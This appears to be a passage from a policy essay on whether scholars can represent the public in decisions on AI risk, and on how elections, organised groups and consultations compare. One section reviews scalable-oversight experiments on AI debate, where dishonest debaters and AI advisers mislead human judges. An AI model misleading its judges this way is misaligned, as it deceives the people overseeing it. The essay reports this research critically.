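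They mostly expect a chamber of discourses to work alongside legislatures, but can imagine giving it greater or even final authority in international decisions where elections are not feasible. The invented panel suggests that the method is much better suited to advising than to deciding, even for AI, where cross-border risks make the larger role tempting. The method justifies having a philosopher present the case against a release, but not counting her as a tenth of the public.

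### What people would want if they knew more

Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament owed them his judgement as well as his effort, and betrayed them if he gave up that judgement for their opinion. On this view, a representative is a *trustee* who does what he thinks is best for people even when they currently prefer something else. Applied to scholars, the argument is that most people have had little time to study AI, so someone who has studied it for years can report what they would think if they had done the same.

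Sometimes this is plausible. For example, if some of the Americans who ranked pathogens low did not know the word, a scholar could reasonably say they would worry more once they did. Salkin also accepts that an expert representative can know things the people she represents do not, and that she can rely on this knowledge without putting herself above them.

A scholar who says what people would want "if they knew more" can easily end up meaning "if they agreed with me". The claim about pathogens is easy to check by explaining the word and asking people again. But when two well-informed philosophers disagree about whether to allow the release, neither can assume that the public would agree with her if it knew more.

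*Socrates Untenured*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on the ethics of biotechnology, divides questions between experts and the public much as HSE did. A gene drive spreads an engineered gene through a wild population and could wipe out a species. Experts have to judge whether it will work and what side effects it might have, but the essay argues that the public must decide what kind of world people want to live in. Kevin Esvelt, who works on gene drives at MIT, goes further and wants the public to have a veto over their development and use.

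The trustee argument works fairly well for the questions that the essay leaves to experts, because a lack of information may be what keeps people from answering them well. It works badly for the question of what kind of world people want. The essay is perhaps too optimistic that inclusive conversations will settle this question, since people might talk for a long time and still disagree, but a scholar who announces the answer in advance doesn't settle it either.

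Burke's voters could also remove him, and he gave up his Bristol seat in 1780 because he was about to lose it. An unelected scholar who calls herself a trustee claims the same freedom of judgement, but the public cannot vote her out.

This objection may seem unfair when applied to people who cannot vote at all, such as future generations, who have a large stake in AI risk. If a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe lasted for a thousand years, the total chance would be about 9.5%, and most of the people threatened would not have been born when the regulator approved the model. Requiring their authorisation would mean that nobody could ever speak for them. Montanaro allows that a claimed constituency might benefit from representation even when it cannot authorise anyone.

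Scholars can say some things on behalf of future people with confidence. People in 2200 will presumably prefer not to die in a man-made epidemic, and someone should remind a committee of this when it is thinking about the next quarter's growth. But the same people would also benefit from a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2040, and we don't know how much risk they would want us to take to get it. One scholar can say that they would demand caution and another that they would demand speed, and nobody from 2200 can correct either of them. Scholars should therefore make such claims more modestly than claims about the living.

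Judges, parents or an official with a legal duty to future generations might also speak for them, so scholars are not the only candidates. *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?* (Revel, 2023) considers other ways of choosing members of parliament, including random selection, as responses to the worry that parliaments pay too little attention to the future.

Children are different because many of them can speak. A fifteen-year-old can describe what it is like when half her class confides in chatbots, and a researcher who has interviewed several hundred teenagers can bring their accounts to a meeting they could not attend. The researcher can also tell the committee which of their concerns surprised her, which is some evidence that she isn't just reporting her own. For a two-year-old, she can only argue about what is in the child's interests, and the parents may well think they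 can do that better.

### When there is no time to ask

Suppose a company tells the regulator on a Friday evening that thieves may have copied its newest model, which can help design a dangerous virus. The regulator must decide over the weekend whether to warn the public. A warning might also alert the thieves that investigators are looking for them. The regulator has no time to consult widely and good reason to keep the details secret. If everyone else present is an engineer or a security official, an ethicist with a security clearance might be the only person likely to ask who would be harmed if the regulator said nothing.

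Salkin gives this argument some support. She thinks there can be good reason to let someone who is unlike a group represent it in a forum that excludes its members. The alternative may be that no one mentions the group at all. Having an ethicist there on Friday night is surely better than having no one ask her question.

This shows that she is useful, but not that she is the best available representative. She has no more time to consult the public than the engineers do, so she can offer only what she already knows. Secrecy doesn't rule out people with a mandate either. Legislatures have committees whose elected members hear classified evidence, and one of them could join the call. And when the regulator chose whom to admit, it can hardly use the public's absence to prove that the ethicist had to stand in.

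Emergencies are also temporary, so the regulator could make its decision lapse after a few weeks unless an accountable minister renewed it, and publish its reasons once the danger had passed. It could also publish general limits beforehand, as HSE did for nuclear power, so that it would not have to rely on an ethicist's intuition alone during the emergency. Most decisions to release a model leave far more time. A company that has spent months training a model can usually wait while the regulator hears from more people.

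### The cost of saying nothing

Academics are so used to describing other people's needs that they may not notice when they have started speaking for them. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) observes that philosophers and social theorists are authorized by their academic positions to speak for others, and asks whether that authority is legitimate. She is especially concerned about people who speak for those less privileged than themselves. Some feminists concluded that people should speak only for themselves and help others to do the same.

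Alcoff offers four checks rather than a single answer. In her view, speakers should question their urge to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, take responsibility for what they say, and look at the effects of their words. The sociologist at the AI meeting could use all four. She might notice, for instance, that she wants to answer the chair's question partly because it is flattering, and that "society would not accept this" sounds more authoritative from a professor than from a bus driver. But she would be checking herself, and the bus driver might never learn whether she had done so.

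A rule against speaking for others would do serious harm. Salkin describes how American politicians avoid defending registered sex offenders, even when residency restrictions leave them with nowhere to live, because voters would punish anyone who did. A documentary maker and an advocacy group took up their interests instead. The equivalent in AI policy might be an undocumented migrant whom a government's software has wrongly flagged. He cannot vote, and he might risk deportation if he testified. A legal scholar who has studied fifty such cases may be the only person able and willing to describe his situation to the committee.

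If scholars stay silent, they also let less scrupulous people speak unopposed. Salkin quotes a version of this argument from W. E. B. Du Bois, who in 1903 supported training Black leaders because he thought half-trained demagogues would otherwise take their places. If the sociologist refuses to discuss what people want, an industry lobbyist may tell the committee that the public is eager for the new model. She should challenge him, but she can do so by asking for his evidence and describing hers, without claiming that the public sent her.

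In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò explains why turning to a member of the group in question often fails too. Helen, a freelance journalist, offered him a story she felt unable to write because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he says, they probably would not have been on the phone together. The education that made him unlike the people in the story had also made him someone a journalist would call.

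Governments that appoint a professor from an underrepresented group to an AI committee can make Helen's mistake on a larger scale. Táíwò notes that about 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. A Nigerian-born law professor at an American university might well improve the committee, and Táíwò accepts that listening to someone like her is often better than what happened before. But if the other members defer to her as the voice of poor Nigerians, they are deferring to someone who reached the committee partly because her life was so different from the lives of poor Nigerians.

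Táíwò's alternative is to build new rooms, as residents did during the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water source in 2014, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled. The state's environment department, which had fifty scientists, insisted that the water was safe and produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. The residents recruited their own scientists, handed out testing kits to neighbours and proved the report wrong. The official who oversaw the switch was African American, like many of the people it harmed, but having an official of their own race did not protect them.

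The outside scientists supplied laboratories and expertise to Flint residents who were already speaking for themselves. AI risk is harder to document in one respect, because people cannot take samples from a catastrophe that has not happened. But workers can record how scheduling software affects their shifts, and scholars can help them turn those records into evidence.

### From warehouse workers to society

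Suppose the committee moves on to AI systems that set the pace of work in warehouses, and a sociologist says she speaks for the 4,000 members of a warehouse workers' association. For her claim to hold, the members would have to have authorised her, directly or through elected officers. She would also have to consult them, tell the committee where they disagreed, and let them see what she had said. They would need to be able to correct or replace her, and if the company offered a compromise, she would have to take it back to them before accepting.

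She wouldn't need to have worked in a warehouse, although that might help her notice things. Training in sociology would help too, since she would know how to interview workers without leading them towards her own conclusions.

Many groups have no association that could do this. A scholar who speaks for undocumented migrants has a weaker claim, but she can strengthen it by talking to as many of them as she safely can, explaining how she found them, and giving her place to one of them when they can safely appear. She can ask the committee to protect them but should not bargain away their interests. Salkin is stricter about groups whose oppressors said they were incapable of governing themselves. An outsider should defer to such a group unless it has authorised her and she is in active conversation with its members.

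"Society" meets almost none of these conditions. It isn't clear whether it includes people abroad, who share the risk. Citizens can authorise a scholar by electing her, but people abroad have no comparable way to choose her. She could consult only a tiny fraction of either group.

People also disagree about AI. Americans in the Verasight survey had no majority view on whether its benefits outweigh its risks. If the sociologist told the committee that society thinks the benefits are greater, she would misdescribe the views of nearly two-thirds of respondents, and she would misdescribe almost as many if she said the opposite. She could report the full breakdown instead, but then she would no longer be speaking for anyone.

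The hardest condition to meet is that people can correct whoever speaks for them. If the sociologist misrepresents the warehouse workers, their association can write to the committee and tell it to stop listening to her. A bus driver who objects to what she said about society can write too, but he speaks only for himself, and the committee can reply that other people agree with her.

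## What do scholars contribute if they are not representatives?

A sociologist who cannot speak for society can still earn her seat on the committee by knowing things it needs to know. The committee keeps its engineers for the same reason, and they have no mandate from the public either, so her lack of one is not a reason to give her seat to another engineer.

A scholar's contribution depends on her field. Some scholars measure how AI affects people or what people think of it. Others find value judgements in documents that look purely technical, test moral and legal arguments, or help a regulator consult the public well. Few can do all of this, so a committee should look for the skill it lacks.

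### Measuring what AI does to people

An engineer can count how often a chatbot flatters its users, but someone has to study the users to find out whether the flattery changes what they do. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) cite recent large experiments on AI flattery and on people's emotional reliance on AI. Such work is still scarce. The team surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers in every field valued studies of people more than their current practice reflected, and technical researchers worked with other disciplines the least. A policy manager at a non-profit organisation told the team that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

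Cost explains part of the gap. One interviewee designed a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI but lost the grant for it, while another said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. The sample came largely from one conference on safe and ethical AI, and people who answer a survey about studying people are probably more interested in such research than their colleagues are. The true gap between technical researchers and the rest may therefore be wider than the survey found.

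The researchers also saw less advantage in studying people when a risk was further in the future. This makes sense for an AI catastrophe, but scholars can still study how well people judge the evidence about one.

### What became of a call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, called for research of this kind in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They wanted experiments on human judgement, not someone to speak for society, although the title could be read that way. Developers train AI systems partly on people's opinions about which answers are better. If a system knows more than the people judging it, they may reward answers that merely sound right.

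One proposed remedy is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is correct. Irving and Askell thought debate might correct the mistakes of good judges but worsen those of bad judges, and nobody knew which kind most people were. AI systems could not yet argue well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using human debaters instead. They listed seven questions for social scientists, including whether training improves judges and whether groups judge better than individuals. They mostly left aside the values of groups because even one person's values posed a hard enough problem.

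OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which announced the paper, said the company planned to hire social scientists to work on these questions full-time. The first results, described by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in *Writeup*, came from OpenAI's experiments in the second half of 2019, in which an honest and a dishonest debater argued before a judge. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time. Debates did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters could dodge questions and draw attention away from their weak points.

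Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after hearing from a single human adviser. With AI debaters and advisers the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no clear advantage.

The AI systems have since become much better at arguing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read an exchange about it and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not really change after a session with a single AI adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). Guessing would be right half the time, so people were still far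 from reliable after a debate.

A single adviser can also mislead people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when an AI adviser argued against what they believed. A committee hearing differs from an online experiment, but these results give the regulator reason to worry if the only person explaining the new model works for the company that built it.

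The research programme has survived, though it is still small relative to the problem. Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems for a funding programme, credits the 2019 paper as its inspiration. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a later paper Irving co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still describes the human judgements used in training as "strikingly under-examined".

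None of this work required social scientists to say what the public wants. The same method couldn't settle that question, because Carro and colleagues had to know which statements were true to score their judges. Nobody has a verified answer to whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe is worth accepting. Irving and Askell expected people to keep disagreeing about values after careful reflection, and suggested that an AI system facing such a disagreement could refer it back to people for further discussion.

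### Value judgements in technical documents

Risk assessments contain many choices that look technical to the people who make them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) review how developers manage the risks of the most advanced models. They note that developers decide during planning, before measuring anything, which impacts to focus on, which outsiders to talk to and how much risk to accept.

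One developer's safety policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, shows how much can depend on one word. The company puts a model in its most serious category if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the attacks on its list, and it promises to stop development if it cannot reduce that risk. It weighs lower risks against benefits. Suppose a model cut the time needed to prepare an attack from two years to two weeks. A determined group could have prepared the attack without it, so the model might not "uniquely" enable anything, and the company could decide that the benefits were worth the risk.

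One argument for the company's definition is that a rule that counted every small increase in danger could block almost any useful model. But by including the word "uniquely", the company takes a moral position on how far a company is responsible for making harm easier. A philosopher of risk could point this out, and the committee could then ask the company to defend its position.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the industry's current focus on misuse as narrow. An assessment that counts only deliberate attacks will give a low risk score to a model that terrorists can't use, even if hospitals come to rely on it and it fails.

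Engineers can spot such choices as well. One technical researcher complained to Bo and colleagues about peers who score a model's goodness from 0 to 100 on a scale they made up. But scholars have more practice at this kind of criticism and usually a smaller stake in the product.

### Testing moral and legal arguments

Suppose the company tells the committee that it may as well release the model because a rival will soon release something similar. A philosopher can distinguish the claim that holding back would prevent little harm from the claim that the risk is small. Holding back may prevent little harm if the rival's model is certain to appear, but that depends on a prediction, and the company's release might itself make the rival hurry. Even if the prediction is right, the argument doesn't show that the risk is small, and the rival could use the same argument to justify releasing first.

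Conceptual work can also show who is missing from an argument. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) borrows a model from economics in which a *principal* delegates work to an *agent*. On this account, AI systems go wrong when they have badly specified objectives or different information from the people they serve. The model makes it natural to ask who the principal is. Scheduling software, for example, might do exactly what a warehouse's managers want and still work against the night-shift workers.

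Lawyers can tell a committee what a rule requires in practice. The EU's AI Act requires institutions that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. *Judges-in-the-loop* (2026) considers what happens if a court gives this job to the judges who use the system. Judges bring professional duties and skills to it, but also motives and biases. A judge who has relied on the system's advice for months might be badly placed to notice when it is wrong.

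The court could learn from a good legal analysis whether this arrangement would satisfy the Act, and perhaps how to improve it, but not whether people want software to influence verdicts at all.

### Computer scientists write about society without scholars

Technical researchers increasingly discuss society without help from the disciplines that study it. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, analysed 101,919 AI papers posted to an online archive between 2014 and 2024. They classified authors by their earlier publications and trained a program to recognise sentences about ethical values or social problems, such as privacy or hate speech. They ran the program on each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion when they could extract them.

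| | Teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar | Teams of computer scientists and engineers only |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a paper's sentences about society | 20.9% | 7.8% |
| Share of all sentences about society, 2014 | 25.7% | 49.0% |
| Share of all sentences about society, 2024 | 3.8% | 71.2% |

The first column leaves out teams that also included natural scientists or medical researchers, which is why the shares don't add up to 100%. A paper is still much more likely to discuss society when scholars help write it, but they now write only a small part of this literature's discussion of society. The proportion of papers by computer scientists alone hardly changed over the decade, so their growing share of that discussion came mostly from writing more about society.

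The decline may look worse than it is. Technical researchers use the archive far more than philosophers or lawyers, who mostly publish elsewhere, and some of the "computer scientists" may be social scientists who use computational methods. The program also counted any mention of social problems, even a sentence about fairness in an introduction that might have had no effect on the research.

Markus and colleagues suggest that social scientists could make a distinctive contribution by connecting AI research with the public's concerns, since researchers and the public often have different priorities. This is a sensible role. A sociologist could compare the harms that papers discuss with the harms that people mention in interviews, then tell the committee what researchers have neglected, and others could check her comparison.

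### Who writes the briefing papers?

A scholar who wants to connect research with the public may end up organising a citizens' panel, in which members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations. It helps to know how groups reason. Among the group methods that Carro and colleagues tried with people, a weighted vote was the most accurate, raising the share of correct answers from 45.8% to 65.3%. They also found that in deliberating panels of like-minded judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. The reverse was true in diverse panels. Their experiments used AI judges as well as people, so the findings are only suggestive for citizens' panels, but organisers could test them there.

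The organiser also has a great deal of power. She might ask the panel "Should the regulator allow this model?" or "What conditions should the regulator attach to this model?", and the second question assumes that the model will be released. She also chooses which experts speak and writes the papers that members read beforehand. Presentation can sway members even when the evidence is honest. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which the way one side presented its arguments shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

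A scholar also has interests of her own. A professor who advises the regulator to hold a panel and then wins the contract to run it is in much the same position as an engineer who recommends safety tests that her company sells. The professor may be right that the panel is needed. But she gains funding, publications and a reason for the regulator to call her again, and she would find it awkward to report that the panel had been a waste of money.

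In *The Promises and Realities of Integration in Synthetic Biology*, Carter and Mankad (2021), social scientists at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, openly list greater funding opportunities among the benefits of working with biologists. They also warn that outsiders may suspect bias when one part of an organisation develops a technology and another evaluates its social effects. Without independent oversight, they write, an attempt to consult the public can turn into a campaign to educate it about a technology's benefits. British scientists had similarly asked social scientists to help win acceptance for synthetic biology.

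A panel on AI can also go wrong in the opposite direction if its organiser has built her career on criticising AI companies and chooses speakers who make every model sound dangerous. Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for research that includes people superficially to make its results look valid, and a consultation can do the same for a decision that somebody has already made.

The regulator can reduce these risks by giving control of the materials to an oversight group whose members want different outcomes. For the new model, the group might include someone from the company, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, a doctor who hopes to use the model and a specialist in hiring discrimination. They would review the question, the speakers and the briefing papers before the panel met. They wouldn't have to agree on everything, because the organiser could publish any remaining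 objections beside the text for panel members to read.

The organiser should publish the rejected drafts, the list of speakers and her funding, so that outsiders can check her choices. She should also announce beforehand how she will judge whether the panel worked. Liu and colleagues, for example, publicly registered their main hypothesis before running their experiment, which made it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Someone else should evaluate the panel, and its members should be able to call speakers she left out.

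Someone still has to choose the oversight group, and its members could all share an assumption that none of them notices. If they all live in the regulator's country, for example, they may forget farmers abroad who bear the same risk. These precautions also take time and money, but they would make the regulator much less likely to mistake one scholar's opinions for the public's.

### Questions for the sociologist

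A committee can avoid much of the confusion by asking a scholar more precise questions than "What does society think?" The table assumes that the scholar has the relevant expertise.

| Question | Can she answer as an expert? |
|---|---|
| What have surveys found about people's views on AI and jobs? | Yes |
| How has scheduling software changed the lives of warehouse workers? | Yes, if she or others have studied them |
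| Which harms does the company's risk assessment leave out? | Yes, with help from engineers |
| Which of those harms matter most? | No, this needs the public |
| Does the rival's likely release justify this one? | She can test the argument, but weighing the risk needs the public |
| Does the planned human oversight satisfy the AI Act? | Yes, if she is a lawyer |
| Did a citizens' panel hear balanced evidence? | Yes, if she did not organise it |
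| Is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe worth accepting for better medicines? | No, this needs the public |

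## How well do elections, organised groups and open consultations bring the public in?

A regulator in a democracy that wants the public's answer about the 1-in-10,000 risk can already look to the politicians people elect, the organisations they join and the comments they send when a government asks for them. Scholars have no mandate from the public and only sometimes share its views, but that matters less if these routes represent the public no better than scholars do.

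### One vote for everything

Elections are the only route that includes nearly every adult citizen. People can vote whether or not they have ever thought about AI, and the winners have the authority to make rules that bind even those who voted against them. Voters can also take this authority back. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more hearings on the AI industry once Democrats take control of the US Congress in January 2027, following the November elections. But nobody can tell from the election results how much AI risk those voters would accept.

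Elections are a blunt way to hold a government accountable, as a Dutch scandal shows. The tax authorities wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, using an algorithm that disproportionately picked out families with dual nationality. *Regulating AI without the people* describes one of these parents, Franciska Manuputty, a single mother who was ordered to repay €30,000 and ended up relying on food banks. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but two months later the prime minister's party came first in the general election and he stayed in office. Voters could have removed him, but they were also choosing who would manage the pandemic, the economy and much else.

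AI policy has the same problem. Someone who prefers one candidate on health care and another on AI can vote for only one of them, and if AI is her eighth priority, neither candidate loses much by ignoring her views on it. This may be changing, since a poll by Hashim's publication, *Transformer*, found that voters want the next US president to support slowing AI down, though they could want this without choosing a president because of it.

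### What the pending US bills would give the public

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

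Each of these proposals would move some decisions from companies to officials who answer indirectly to voters. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Voters elect the president, who nominates the Secretary, and the senators, who confirm the choice. The link to voters was less direct in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary, who would write the rules and license private organisations to check the companies.

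Ordinary people would get little else from the three bills. Hashim and colleagues mention no citizens' panel, no public seat at the regulator and no public vote on how much risk is acceptable, although their comparison is short and may leave out minor provisions. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed public comment on three sets of rules. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which could help victims after the harm is done. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so Californians could still complain to their state legislature as well as to Congress.

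One earlier draft came closer to the central question. A separate summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's definitions. To define that term, elected politicians would have to say something about how much risk is acceptable, unless they left the choice to an official.

The bills' sponsors describe learning about AI mainly from specialists. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE draft's three sponsors, says they are still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Schiff says he has spent four years learning from "experts, companies and researchers" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Consulting specialists is sensible, and voters can remove a senator who acts on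 bad advice, which they cannot do to a scholar on an advisory board.

Companies also have much better access to legislators than most voters, who have no staff to write bills for them. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft federal bill the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. This is one critic's reading, and legislators did not have to accept the draft. The SAFE outline and the MONITOR Act, both stricter than the FRONTIER Act, came out within the next two months.

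A bill also does nothing for the public until it passes. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September. Most of the measures in the SAFE draft would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it.

The farmer abroad who bears the same added risk has no vote for Congress. His own government can speak for him in international talks if it has a seat and he has some influence over it. In 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to governments and other groups. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups found that women and Indigenous peoples were insufficiently represented and that participants from outside government had few chances to engage directly with governments.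 They also asked for help with visas, especially for people from poorer countries. The coalitions have an interest in a larger role for groups like themselves, but people who can't get visas are still unable to speak at the meeting in person. The Dialogue also has no power to stop a company in another country from releasing a model.

### Who can replace the spokesperson?

Organised groups can follow AI policy between elections and campaign on a single issue. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and other groups in a letter to the Senate. They called for independent audits of advanced models and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

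They may have helped change the debate over state laws. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three main proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. A run of alarming AI incidents that summer could explain the shift just as well as the letter.

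The letter's demand for government standards also fits US polling, in which more than half of Americans worry more about too little regulation of AI than too much. By the substantive test, these groups were probably representing many people fairly well on this point. Whether those people also authorised the groups to represent them depends on the group.

Suppose a union and a foundation-funded advocacy group both speak for warehouse workers. American federal law requires most local unions to elect their officers by secret ballot at least every three years, so if the union's president supports scheduling software that the members hate, they can vote her out. The advocacy group's board chooses its director and often its own new members too. If the director misdescribes what the workers want, they can complain, but only the board or the foundations can do much about it. The workers would have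 similarly little power over a professor who spoke for them.

The union's mandate is narrow, however. Its members chose their president to bargain over pay and shifts, and may never have discussed catastrophic risk with her. About nine in ten American workers don't belong to a union. The union may also have good reasons to oppose a model that would replace its warehouse workers, and its president would be doing her job by opposing it, but she wouldn't be speaking for patients elsewhere who would benefit from the model.

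Unlike the union, the advocacy group can employ people who understand how models fail, defend migrants or children whom no union has organised, and raise an unpopular objection without first winning popular support. These are good reasons to invite it to a hearing, but they don't entitle it to accept a compromise on behalf of the people it describes.

Having members doesn't always solve the problem either. Amnesty International, which called the Dutch tax authorities' practice "digital ethnic profiling", has members who can vote in its national organisations, but they may include few of the accused parents. As with Bono and ONE, the people who can hold the organisation to account are mostly not the people it is speaking about. Amnesty still helped the parents by investigating what had happened to them.

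Indigenous governments need their own category. Most First Nations in Canada elect a chief and council, while others choose leaders by custom, which can include heredity. These leaders govern a people and can negotiate on its behalf. A campaign for Indigenous rights usually can't, even if it employs better AI specialists. A ministry that lists both as "stakeholders" ignores this difference. One nation's consent also doesn't count as consent from the others.

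Few governments have a regular way to involve organised groups in AI policy. The Global Index on Responsible AI, compiled by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, compares 135 countries. The think tank's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that only 36 of these countries, or 27%, have working mechanisms for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance.

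Even this figure may overstate how well governments do. This part of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) covers mechanisms that are "foreseen and/or ongoing", and the index doesn't assess whether any of the measures it records work. It also counts research organisations as civil society, alongside unions and community groups, so a government could score well partly because it consults academics. On the other hand, the figure could be too low, because the researchers relied on public documents from November 2023 to September 2025 and may have missed informal contacts and anything more recent.

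### Who answers a call for comments?

A government can avoid choosing among these groups by inviting everyone to comment. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Aaronson and Moreno compared three such invitations. Australia asked about safe and responsible AI in general, Colombia about a plan for adopting AI ethically, and the United States about models whose parameters, or "weights", anyone can download. They sorted the replies by who sent them. The second row below uses rounded population figures.

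| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Inhabitants per reply | 52,000 | 1 million | 700,000 |
| Time to reply | About two months | Five weeks | Nine days |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities, think tanks and research bodies | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profit groups | 14% | 5% | 4% |

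(The Australian percentages cover only the 447 replies that the government published.)

A consultation in Colombia was open to everyone, but most of its 73 replies came from academics. If the ministry had treated those replies as the public's view, it would have let scholars represent the public without appointing any of them. The comparison with the United States isn't exact, because respondents in Colombia were asked which sector they worked in, while an American professor who wrote in her own name may have been counted as an individual. But Colombian shopkeepers and farmers are unlikely to have been well represented. The ministry had released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

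The American officials gave people more time but asked nine main questions with 52 parts. They advertised the consultation through speeches and a notice in the government's official journal. Most replies came from individuals, some of whom identified themselves only by a job such as "artist" or "systems engineer". Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless describe the respondents as insiders with a stake in the argument over open and closed models. The anonymous respondents strongly favoured open models.

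Australia made the greatest effort. Besides collecting written replies, ministers and officials held an online town hall with 345 participants and eleven smaller meetings that filled 204 places in total. The consultation overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suggest the scandal may have made Australians keener to reply. The government didn't publish who attended the meetings, so outsiders can't check whether they included people like those Robodebt had harmed.

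The governments' responses were modest in all three countries. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content largely unchanged. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant ones, but the plan didn't show which. The American agency said it had listened to people's concerns but didn't explain how they had affected its report. Australia, by contrast, summarised what people had said and responded to particular submissions, including one from the American software company Salesforce. Its main concrete step was to set up a temporary group of experts.

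Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems fair for Colombia and the United States but a little harsh on Australia, where people had asked for specialised oversight and got some. Influence is also hard to see from outside, since an official may quietly drop a bad idea after reading a good objection. A government can also listen carefully to a comment and still reject it for good reasons. The better complaint is that most people who replied could not find out what the government had done with their comments or why. Aaronson and Moreno cite OECD figures showing that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

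Consultations can have more influence when organisations with time and expertise take part. The EU received almost 430 submissions on its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI in late 2024. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, they helped shape both the text and the plan for monitoring it. But the submissions came from industry, academia and civil society groups, so this was a success for organised groups more than for the public at large.

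### Why more replies may not help

People who reply to a consultation choose themselves, so they may differ from everyone else in the opinions the government wants to know about. This is a bigger problem than the low number of replies, because a survey of 500 people can describe a country quite well if they are chosen at random.

Suppose a country has a million adults, of whom 60% would refuse to allow the new AI model's release and 40% would allow it. Most opponents are only mildly worried, so one in 10,000 of them writes to the regulator. The supporters include many software developers who want to use the model, and four in 10,000 of them write.

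| | Adults | Chance of replying | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would refuse the release | 600,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 60 |
| Would allow the release | 400,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 160 |

The regulator receives 220 replies, and 73% of them favour the release, although most of the country is against it. If a big advertising campaign made everyone ten times as likely to reply, the regulator would receive 2,200 replies, still with 73% in favour, and would be more confident in the same wrong result. A random survey of 220 adults would usually put support somewhere between 33% and 47%, which is imprecise but correctly shows a majority against.

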